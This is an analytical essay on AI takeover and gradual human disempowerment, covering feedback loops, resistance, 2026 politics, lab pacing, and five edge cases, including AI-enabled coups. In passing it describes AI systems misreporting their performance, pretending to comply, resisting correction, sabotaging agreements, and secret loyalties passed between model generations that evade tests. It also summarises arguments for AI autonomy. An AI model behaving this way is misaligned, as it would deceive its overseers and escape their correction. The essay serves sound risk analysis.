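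Bullock and colleagues add that officials bring loyalties and a sense of personal responsibility to their work, and that AI agents may not reliably do the same. Officials also soften the law by overlooking small offences. For example, human drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and the police seldom pull them over. Tesla's driving software learned to do this from human drivers, and in 2022 the company had to recall it. If AI enforced every rule against people as strictly as this one was enforced against Tesla, a government could find a reason to punish almost anyone.

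### Premise 3: losses in one area spread to others

Suppose AI companies grow rich by replacing office workers. They can spend some of the money lobbying against limits on AI and advertising to make it seem normal for a machine to run a school. The resulting laws and attitudes help them replace more people, which makes them richer still. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes loops like this between the economy, culture and the state. The companies' growing influence over the state could make it less likely to protect people's jobs. Governments could also use AI to shape what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

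Whether such a loop ends in disaster depends on how strong it is. In a simple model, each point of influence that people lose causes them to lose another *g* points at the next step, through its effects elsewhere. If *g* is less than 1, the losses shrink at each step, and an initial loss of 1 point grows to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *g*), which is 2 points when *g* is 0.5 and 10 when *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left.

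*g* is plausibly greater than zero, but nobody has measured it. It also depends on how people react. If *g* would be 0.9 without a backlash, a backlash that wins back 0.4 points for every point lost lowers it to 0.5 and cuts the total loss from 10 points to 2. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it.

### Premise 4: people will not or cannot take control back

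Hendrycks and colleagues think people could become unable to regain their influence, because societies would come to depend on AI as they now depend on the power grid, which nobody can switch off without causing immense harm. People would also lose the skills they would need to take back control.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government could lose those skills. AI systems that select information to attract attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow dangers. The government moves its analysts from long-term work to one emergency after another, and the economists who could have forecast the next crisis leave. The government then hands more decisions to AI because its remaining staff cannot keep up. Once its expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs so much that the money always goes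 to the latest crisis.

In Sahoo's simulations, this process becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and the rules reserve some attention for important problems. These figures depend on assumptions that Sahoo chose, so they can't be used to predict real dates. But the mechanism is plausible, since most organisations find it hard to pay for expertise that they hope not to need.

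### Conflict, mobilisation and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios like this one contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They project current trends forward as if technology developed by its own logic, while people mostly look on as they lose control. In terms of the simple model, they leave out nearly everything that could lower *g*. Jedlička therefore thinks a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely, and describes several ways people might interrupt it.

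People act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expectations can also prevent an outcome, if people who expect AI to disempower them organise to stop it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when such expectations become strong enough to change how AI develops. This could happen without AI first reaching a particular level of ability.

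Jedlička also points to a long history of organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already held hunger strikes and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy. A disempowerment that was "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, would have to happen despite all these differences.

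But not everyone would resist. People whose jobs depended on AI companies might defend those companies, and others might become attached to the AI systems. In one study that Jedlička cites, young children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. Jedlička therefore expects conflict between supporters and opponents of AI, but does not predict who would win.

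The critique is slightly unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. It answers "not necessarily" and proposes some ways to slow the process. But it says much more about the pressures towards disempowerment than about resistance to them, and Jedlička is right that societies have rarely accepted large economic changes without resistance. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control without trying to take it back.

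It is a weaker reason to think that they could succeed. The machine-breakers lost. Irwin and colleagues note that British workers had too little bargaining power during the first industrial revolution, so their real wages stagnated for about forty years while output per worker grew quickly. Workers gained much more influence later, when factories and armies needed them in huge numbers. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that manufacturing jobs helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. The screenwriters won their strike because the studios still needed scripts. Much of the successful resistance has therefore relied on the kind of leverage that, according to the second premise, AI would take away.

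People who organise while employers and governments still need them have a much better chance of success than people who wait until they have lost their influence. Jedlička's social singularity could come before that loss, because it depends on what people expect rather than on what has already happened to them. But Jedlička accepts that disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. People have escaped from many technological traps, but Jedlička warns that they may not escape from one involving AI that is more intelligent than they are.

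### Elections and delays in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of whether people would mobilise. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI once they take control in January 2027. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026), strong AI laws have become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign them.

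Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups in favour of AI safety did well. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies can buy political influence, at least for now. But AI does not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The main campaign issues also had little to do with who will run government offices in twenty years. A law about electricity bills, for example, would not stop a pensions agency from handing its files to AI. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) presented gradual disempowerment to its readers as a new idea.

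AI companies have also slowed themselves down a little. OpenAI paused some of its work after a security failure, and Anthropic slowed down without having had one. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than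 a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of six weeks. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and nothing obliged its competitors to wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's view that Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction, but that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

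Anthropic has also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of such waits. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect was small because researchers could carry on with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's first proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, but changed the slower speed to 85 km/h after reading the second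 essay.

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' account of competition, a company in such a close race would be unlikely to slow down voluntarily, and any delay would be short, as this one was. The forecasts are uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred for the training delay to provide Amodei's extra year. The delay also did not stop organisations from replacing people with models already on sale.

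### A state too strong or too weak

If governments do act, they will have to avoid two opposite dangers. Bullock and colleagues use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between two kinds of state. The despotic Leviathan is so strong that it suppresses society, and the absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order or protect people's rights. A society stays in the corridor only while the state and its citizens keep each other in check.

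AI could upset this balance in either direction. It could help a state watch every camera and read every financial record, so that hardly anyone could organise against it. But it could also help companies, criminals and ordinary people hide money, invent identities and produce more activity than officials could follow. Voters might then keep all their influence over the government through fair elections and still be disempowered, because the government would no longer have much influence over anything else.

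Measures against one danger can increase the other. To stop AI agents from posing as people, a government might require everyone to prove their identity online, but this would also make its critics easier to track. Strong encryption would protect those critics but also help criminals. Bullock and colleagues see some hope in technology that shares only the facts an official needs, such as whether someone is over 18, and in AI agents that represent individual citizens. Such an agent could answer public consultations that its owner had no time to read. But misaligned agents would misreport what people wanted, and people who left politics to their agents might lose interest in it.

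The two dangers support Jedlička's view that different countries could have very different outcomes. They also mean that people could lose influence in more than one way, so preventing the one described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would not be enough.

### If every AI system obeyed its user

The freight example does not require the AI to disobey anyone. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Wilbin in August 2025 that humans could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. He personally estimated a 70% to 80% probability that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

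| Premise | If every system obeys its user | If some systems are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Competition replaces people | Holds, because the users order the replacement | Holds, and systems may exaggerate how well they do the work |
| 2. States serve the people they need | Holds if whoever controls the systems can manage without other people | Holds, and the systems may serve nobody |
| 3. Losses spread | Holds, because companies can tell their systems to lobby and persuade | Holds, and systems may do this without instructions |
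| 4. Nobody takes control back | Weaker, because users could order the systems to return the work | Stronger, because systems might resist or only pretend to comply |

The first three premises hardly depend on misalignment, but the fourth depends on it heavily. If the owner of a freight company regretted the switch, she could tell the AI to hand the planning back, and an obedient system would do so and could even train the new managers. Lost skills are therefore a much smaller obstacle than Hendrycks and colleagues or Sahoo suggest, provided the systems will teach them.

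A contributor to *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, an online discussion, similarly disputes the claim that solving the technical problems would not be enough, citing corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system lets people correct it. The objection is reasonable for people who control AI systems but weaker for everyone else, because a system that accepts correction from the owner of a freight company need not accept it from the drivers she has dismissed.

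If AI systems are obedient, the argument is therefore much stronger for *most* people losing their influence than for everyone losing it. Somebody would still be giving the orders, and a small group might use that position to seize power. Owners and rulers would lose their influence too only if competition left them no real choice. An owner who brought back human managers would lose her customers, and a president who did without automated weapons might lose a war. Even then, owners or presidents could agree to change course together. Obedient systems would carry out the agreement, but misaligned systems might sabotage it or falsely report that they had complied.

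## Lawful, unintended, benevolent and human-led cases

Most people could lose their influence even if every AI system obeyed its owner, and it is unclear whether that would count as an AI takeover. Four other cases are equally hard to classify. The table compares the cases on the five points where definitions differ.

| | Lawful rise | Many narrow goals | Kind administration | Humans keep the Earth | Human coup |
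|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Mostly AI owners, officials and voters | AI systems, each on its own small matter | People, for as long as the AI lets them | People on Earth, AI systems elsewhere | A few people |
| Seized or handed over? | Won under the law | Handed over piece by piece | Either | Either | Seized, by people |
| Do the AI systems have their own goals? | Yes, mostly strange ones | Yes, but narrow ones | Yes, kind ones | Yes, very wide ones | None that conflict with the plotters' |
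| Can humans reverse it? | Only while they can outvote the AI systems | Nobody would resist, but it is hard in practice | Only if the AI agrees | Probably not beyond the Earth | Hardly, without soldiers who might refuse orders |
| Whose interests suffer? | Perhaps nobody's | Anyone the combined result harms | Nobody's, unless freedom itself counts | Perhaps those of future people | Nearly everyone's outside the group |

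### A lawful rise to power

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, described a hypothetical lawful case to Carlsmith in an online exchange, in which a society gives AI systems legal rights. The systems are conscious and extremely capable, and most people regard them as persons, although their goals are mostly strange. They trade, hold office and write laws on the same terms as everyone else, and gradually gain most of the wealth, power and prestige. Humans live well. Many copy their minds onto computers, and some of these people stop calling themselves human. Barnett asked whether this would be a takeover and, if so, a bad one.

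Carlsmith answered that a takeover is any outcome in which AI systems that do not descend directly from human minds have most of the power or resources. Whether Barnett's scenario counts therefore depends partly on how much the copied humans have. Carlsmith would call a takeover bad if AI systems achieved it through violence, law-breaking or another serious breach of the norms by which people cooperate, or if the resulting future had very little value. Barnett's AI systems break no laws, so for Carlsmith, whether a takeover by them would be bad depends on what they do with the world.

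This account is broader than the one in Carlsmith's essay, which requires AI systems to go rogue and so excludes Barnett's case. Bales's definition probably excludes it too, because winning an election isn't really seizing power. The case also falls outside the definition in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, because nobody overpowers anyone. The broad definition includes it only if the AI systems' goals are undesirable by human standards, which strange goals may not be.

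Barnett objects mainly to AI systems that seize power suddenly, by violent or unlawful means. In 2023 he described a peaceful handover, after which AI systems eventually stopped listening to people, as "very bad". He later said he had chosen his words poorly, and that a voluntary transfer of power would probably be good or at least neutral.

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Barnett compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy, which lost most of its influence during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats stayed rich because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Barnett also argues that it is wrong to deny freedom to a sophisticated mind just because it isn't biological. We let children grow up and become powerful, so he thinks we would need a good reason to forbid this to an AI system with similar mental capacities. In *Consider granting AIs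 freedom* (2024), he had made the more practical argument that AI systems have less reason to deceive people if they can pursue their goals legally.

One critic asked Barnett about AI systems that lawfully buy farmland and use it for something else, until many people can no longer provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that mass destitution would be bad but thought it unlikely. He expected automation to create so much wealth that people could live on welfare, charity, dividends, help from relatives, or jobs that customers prefer humans to do, such as childcare. The critic doubted there would be enough of these jobs and did not trust politics to protect people if more than nine in ten depended on welfare or charity.

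The critic has the stronger argument. Barnett defines peaceful disempowerment as a cooperative arrangement that benefits both sides, but a lawful process need not lead to one. Welfare lasts only as long as lawmakers are willing to pay for it, and in this case most lawmakers would be AI systems. If a country with 50 million human voters gave every AI system a vote, a company could lawfully start 60 million copies of its model before the next election, and the copies could vote to abolish human pensions. Barnett accepts that society should grant freedoms to AI cautiously and with limits, and a sensible parliament would not give votes to copies on demand. But people would then be relying on the content of the law for protection, because obedience to the law would not be enough.

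In a comment on Barnett's essay, Lukas Finnveden, who studies AI risks, questioned whether AI systems could get rich by earning money, as the people who displaced the aristocracy did. This would be hard for AI systems because companies could make endless copies of them, and some copies would work for no more than it cost to run them. Humans would also start with all the wealth. If Finnveden is right, AI systems would need laws or strong customs to prop up their wages, or people would have to give them money. A lawful rise would then require help that human lawmakers could refuse.

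People who regard Barnett's case as a takeover to avoid would have to act early, because once the AI systems were legal persons, it would be much harder to justify taking away their property and votes. In another online discussion, a participant used the example of a nursery full of babies who, according to an oracle, will be extremely influential. Even someone who had no objection to their becoming powerful would have reason to take unusual care over their upbringing.

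### Many systems with narrow goals

AI systems could also displace human influence without seeking power or even legal rights. Suppose the residents of a fishing town vote to keep their harbour. An insurer's AI system raises the premiums on old boats, and a bank's system refuses loans to owners who cannot afford the insurance. With fewer boats in the harbour, the port authority's system rents half the quay to a warehouse company. The local news site's system shows the story to few readers because few click on it. Five years later, the harbour has closed. Every system did what its owner wanted, and none had a goal that concerned the harbour.

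A contributor to *What do you imagine, when you imagine “taking over the world”?*, an online discussion, expects something similar to happen to civilisation as a whole. AI would become cheaper, faster and better than human thought, so organisations would use it for one decision after another, until AI systems made most of the decisions that shape the future. The AI systems would not need to coerce anyone, just as image generators did not need to coerce artists.

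Bales compares many AI systems, each taking a few resources, to a plague of locusts, which can strip an area of vegetation. He notes that systems with narrow goals might sometimes act together like a single system with a wide goal.

Bales would not count the harbour's closure as a takeover, because no AI system seized power, though the same process across a whole civilisation could disenfranchise humanity. Carlsmith would exclude it too. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he assumes that an AI system takes part in a takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to help bring one about, and the insurer's system has no such expectation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* requires AI systems to overpower people, which these systems do not do.

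Even the broad definition does not easily cover this case. It requires AI systems to have undesirable goals, though not to seize control, and accurate premiums and sound loans are not undesirable. Including the case means treating the combined result as if it were a goal.

AI makes a difference to the extent that it removes human discretion everywhere at once. Markets closed harbours long before AI, but people ran those markets, and some of them made exceptions. A loan officer might have given a neighbour another year to pay, and an editor who grew up beside the harbour might have put the story on the front page.

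If this process is a danger, testing AI systems one at a time will not reveal it. An inspector could check all four systems for deception and power-seeking and find nothing wrong. Comparing what the residents voted for with what happened would be more useful. None of the systems would resist correction, but the town would have to change several of them together. For example, a subsidy for boat insurance would achieve little if the port authority had already leased out the quay.

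### A kind administration

Another contributor to the same discussion would most suspect an AI takeover if powerful people suddenly stopped making terrible decisions. Suppose this happens and the AI really is kind. In a hypothetical country, parliament sets policy, while a single AI system runs the ministries, the power grid and the police. The system could overrule parliament at any time but has not done so in thirty years.

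Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that even pets with kind owners are not free. He relies on Pettit's view that the power to interfere with people dominates them only if it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces its holder to respect what they consider their interests. A democratic government can tax its citizens without dominating them, because they can challenge the tax and remove the government.

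Sparrow considers several ways an AI system might avoid dominating people. It could ask them what they wanted and then do it, but they would still depend on its willingness to listen. Power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do and people can stop them if the justification fails. Sparrow thinks that even an AI system certain never to *want* to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it did want to. People would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and making its goals permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

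Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Members of the invented parliament would probably fail it, because before each vote some would wonder how the AI system would respond to the result, and a few might vote differently to be safe.

None of the four definitions clearly counts this as a takeover. The AI system has seized nothing, has good goals and leaves the main decisions to parliament. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, an online essay, distinguishes between the point when AI systems make all the important decisions and the point, probably earlier, when people could no longer stop them from taking over. The invented country has passed only the latter.

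Changing the country's institutions might not help. A parliament that dislikes what an independent central bank does can change the bank's mandate. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this kind of remedy fails when domination comes from the gap in ability between people and an AI system, because people could then have a legal right to overrule the system without the practical ability to do so.

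Some philosophers reject Pettit's account of freedom. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper that applies the account to AI, mentions Ian Carter as a defender of the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference. On that view, a power that its holder will almost certainly never use takes away very little freedom. The two views differ most when people can be sure the AI system is kind. If they cannot be sure, even someone who cares only about interference has reason to worry.

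Luck (2024) raises a different objection in *Freedom, AI and God*. God could also interfere in people's choices whenever he liked, so by Sparrow's reasoning we should hope that no God exists, not even a perfectly good one. Many people hope the opposite. Luck concludes that domination isn't always bad, and supports this by imagining a future in which humans corrupted by luxury decide to attack alien civilisations that might one day threaten them. An AI system that could never act against human interests would have to let them, while one that could would stop them. Luck considers the second outcome clearly better, and argues that we should therefore want the *optimal* amount of freedom, which leaves room for someone to step in when that is right, as good parents sometimes do with children.

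The story shows that preventing an atrocity can matter more than freedom, but Luck accepts Sparrow's main claim that people would lose some freedom. The comparison with God also has a weakness, because nobody has to decide whether to create God. People who build a superintelligence would be choosing their own master before they could know how it would behave. Luck is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would use its power well.

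Much AI safety work depends on whether Sparrow or Luck is right. If Sparrow is right, making a superintelligence kind would not be enough, and people who want to stay free have a strong reason not to build one. If Luck is right, kindness might be enough, but the builders would need very good evidence that the system was kind.

### Humans keep the Earth

AI systems might instead leave people a place of their own. In a scenario Bales describes, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a far larger civilisation. The AI systems might spare the Earth because they care a little about people. They might also decide that taking it isn't worth the risk of retaliation, if humans have very destructive weapons that could survive a first attack.

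The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so humans would have a tiny share of it. But they have never controlled the rest, and under the definition of control that Chin and colleagues propose, nobody can lose control they never had. Bales calls this disenfranchisement because he compares the outcome with the influence humanity would otherwise have had. Similarly, a family that was saving up to buy the field next door may feel a loss when a stranger buys it, even though the family never owned it.

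If AI systems expand beyond Earth and make almost all the decisions about the long-term future while humans still run the Earth, the broad definition counts this as a takeover if the AI systems' goals are undesirable. For Carlsmith, it depends on whether they went rogue or people gave them permission to expand. The definition in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* fits poorly, because it requires AI systems to be fully in control, and they are not while humans run the Earth.

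Bales leaves it somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word, because he thinks the word becomes more reasonable as the outcome becomes less desirable. How desirable the outcome is depends partly on whether the AI civilisation is morally good, and on whether morality requires someone to use vast resources for good ends or requires only a flourishing Earth. He also separates the choice to create AI systems from what people owe them afterwards. If AI systems have moral status and outnumber humans in a shared society, it might be just for them to have more influence, but that would not make it desirable to create them.

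People who care mainly about those alive today might happily accept this arrangement, but it could be an enormous loss to those who hope that humans will one day live around many other stars. Both groups have reason to worry that it might not last, because weapons that deter AI systems with the resources of one planet might not deter them once they have the resources of a million. If deterrence failed, people would keep the Earth only with the AI systems' permission, and Sparrow would say that people were no longer free.

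### A coup with obedient machines

AI systems that obey perfectly could still take away most people's freedom if they obey the wrong people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. Until now, plotters have needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help, as many did in Berlin in 1920. If AI systems could replace those people, plotters would no longer need their consent. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

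- **Open loyalty.** During a crisis, an army quickly replaces soldiers with robots. Their training tells them to obey both the law and the president, but not which comes first. When the president gives an unlawful order, some of the robots obey.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company tells its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this on to the next. The army eventually buys robots that pass its tests but will obey him when he orders a coup.
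- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the most capable AI systems to themselves. They use them to hack the army's robots, or to design and build weapons in secret.

The plotters would not need to control the whole army. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. But the scenarios assume AI far more capable than any available when the report appeared in April 2025. AI systems with open or secret loyalties also become dangerous only once armies or governments rely heavily on AI.

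None of the four definitions counts such a coup as an AI takeover, because humans are in charge. Bales and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly treat human seizures of power as a separate danger. Oddly, under Carlsmith's test, a secretly loyal robot that deceives the army using it has not gone rogue, because it does what its designer intended, though this distinction would matter little to the people it arrested.

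Whether AI systems or people lead a takeover matters a great deal for prevention, because the two dangers call for partly opposite measures. To prevent an AI takeover, developers want AI systems that follow instructions and let people shut them down. People plotting a coup would want much the same. Forethought therefore recommends training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. But an AI system that refuses unlawful orders has to judge what the law is. If a president and a supreme court accused each other of breaking the constitution, a robot army that took sides would be deciding who governed the country, which is close to the kind of AI control that the refusals should help prevent.

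Forethought also suggests dividing control of military AI among many officers, or requiring several people to approve important orders. This seems safer, because people would still decide whether to refuse an order. Governments could also buy their systems from several independent suppliers, so that one dishonest company could not corrupt them all. These measures would make an army slower or more expensive, and a leader who wanted absolute power would have a reason to remove them.

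A human coup could also become an AI takeover. Forethought warns that plotters might unknowingly use misaligned AI systems that pretended to be loyal and later seized power themselves. A contributor to *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of Forethought's report, thinks a coup would make this very easy, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could hardly use other people to control them. Even if the systems were loyal, a ruler who received every report from AI could end up merely approving whatever the systems proposed, as some later Ming emperors did with their secretaries' drafts.

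### What to call a case and how bad it is

Whether a case counts as an AI takeover is a poor guide to how bad it would be. A coup of this kind is not one under any of the four definitions, but it could easily be the worst of the five cases for the people who live through it. Barnett's lawful rise is a takeover under the definition Carlsmith gave him, provided the copied humans do not hold most of the power, yet it might turn out well.

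In his exchange with Barnett, Carlsmith suggested separate names for two faults. AI systems achieve an "uncooperative takeover" by violence, law-breaking or similar means, while a "bad-future takeover" leads to a future of very little value. A takeover could be both or neither. These names are clearer than "takeover" alone, but they do not cover a human coup or an unused power to overrule people.

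The choice of words matters when rules depend on it. Suppose a law required companies to report any risk of an "AI takeover", defined as a seizure of power by AI systems. A company would not have to report robots that were secretly loyal to its chief executive, and the insurer in the fishing town would have nothing to report. A better law would avoid the word "takeover" and require companies to answer more specific questions, such as whether one person can command the robots alone and whether the town can still reverse the decisions that closed its harbour.
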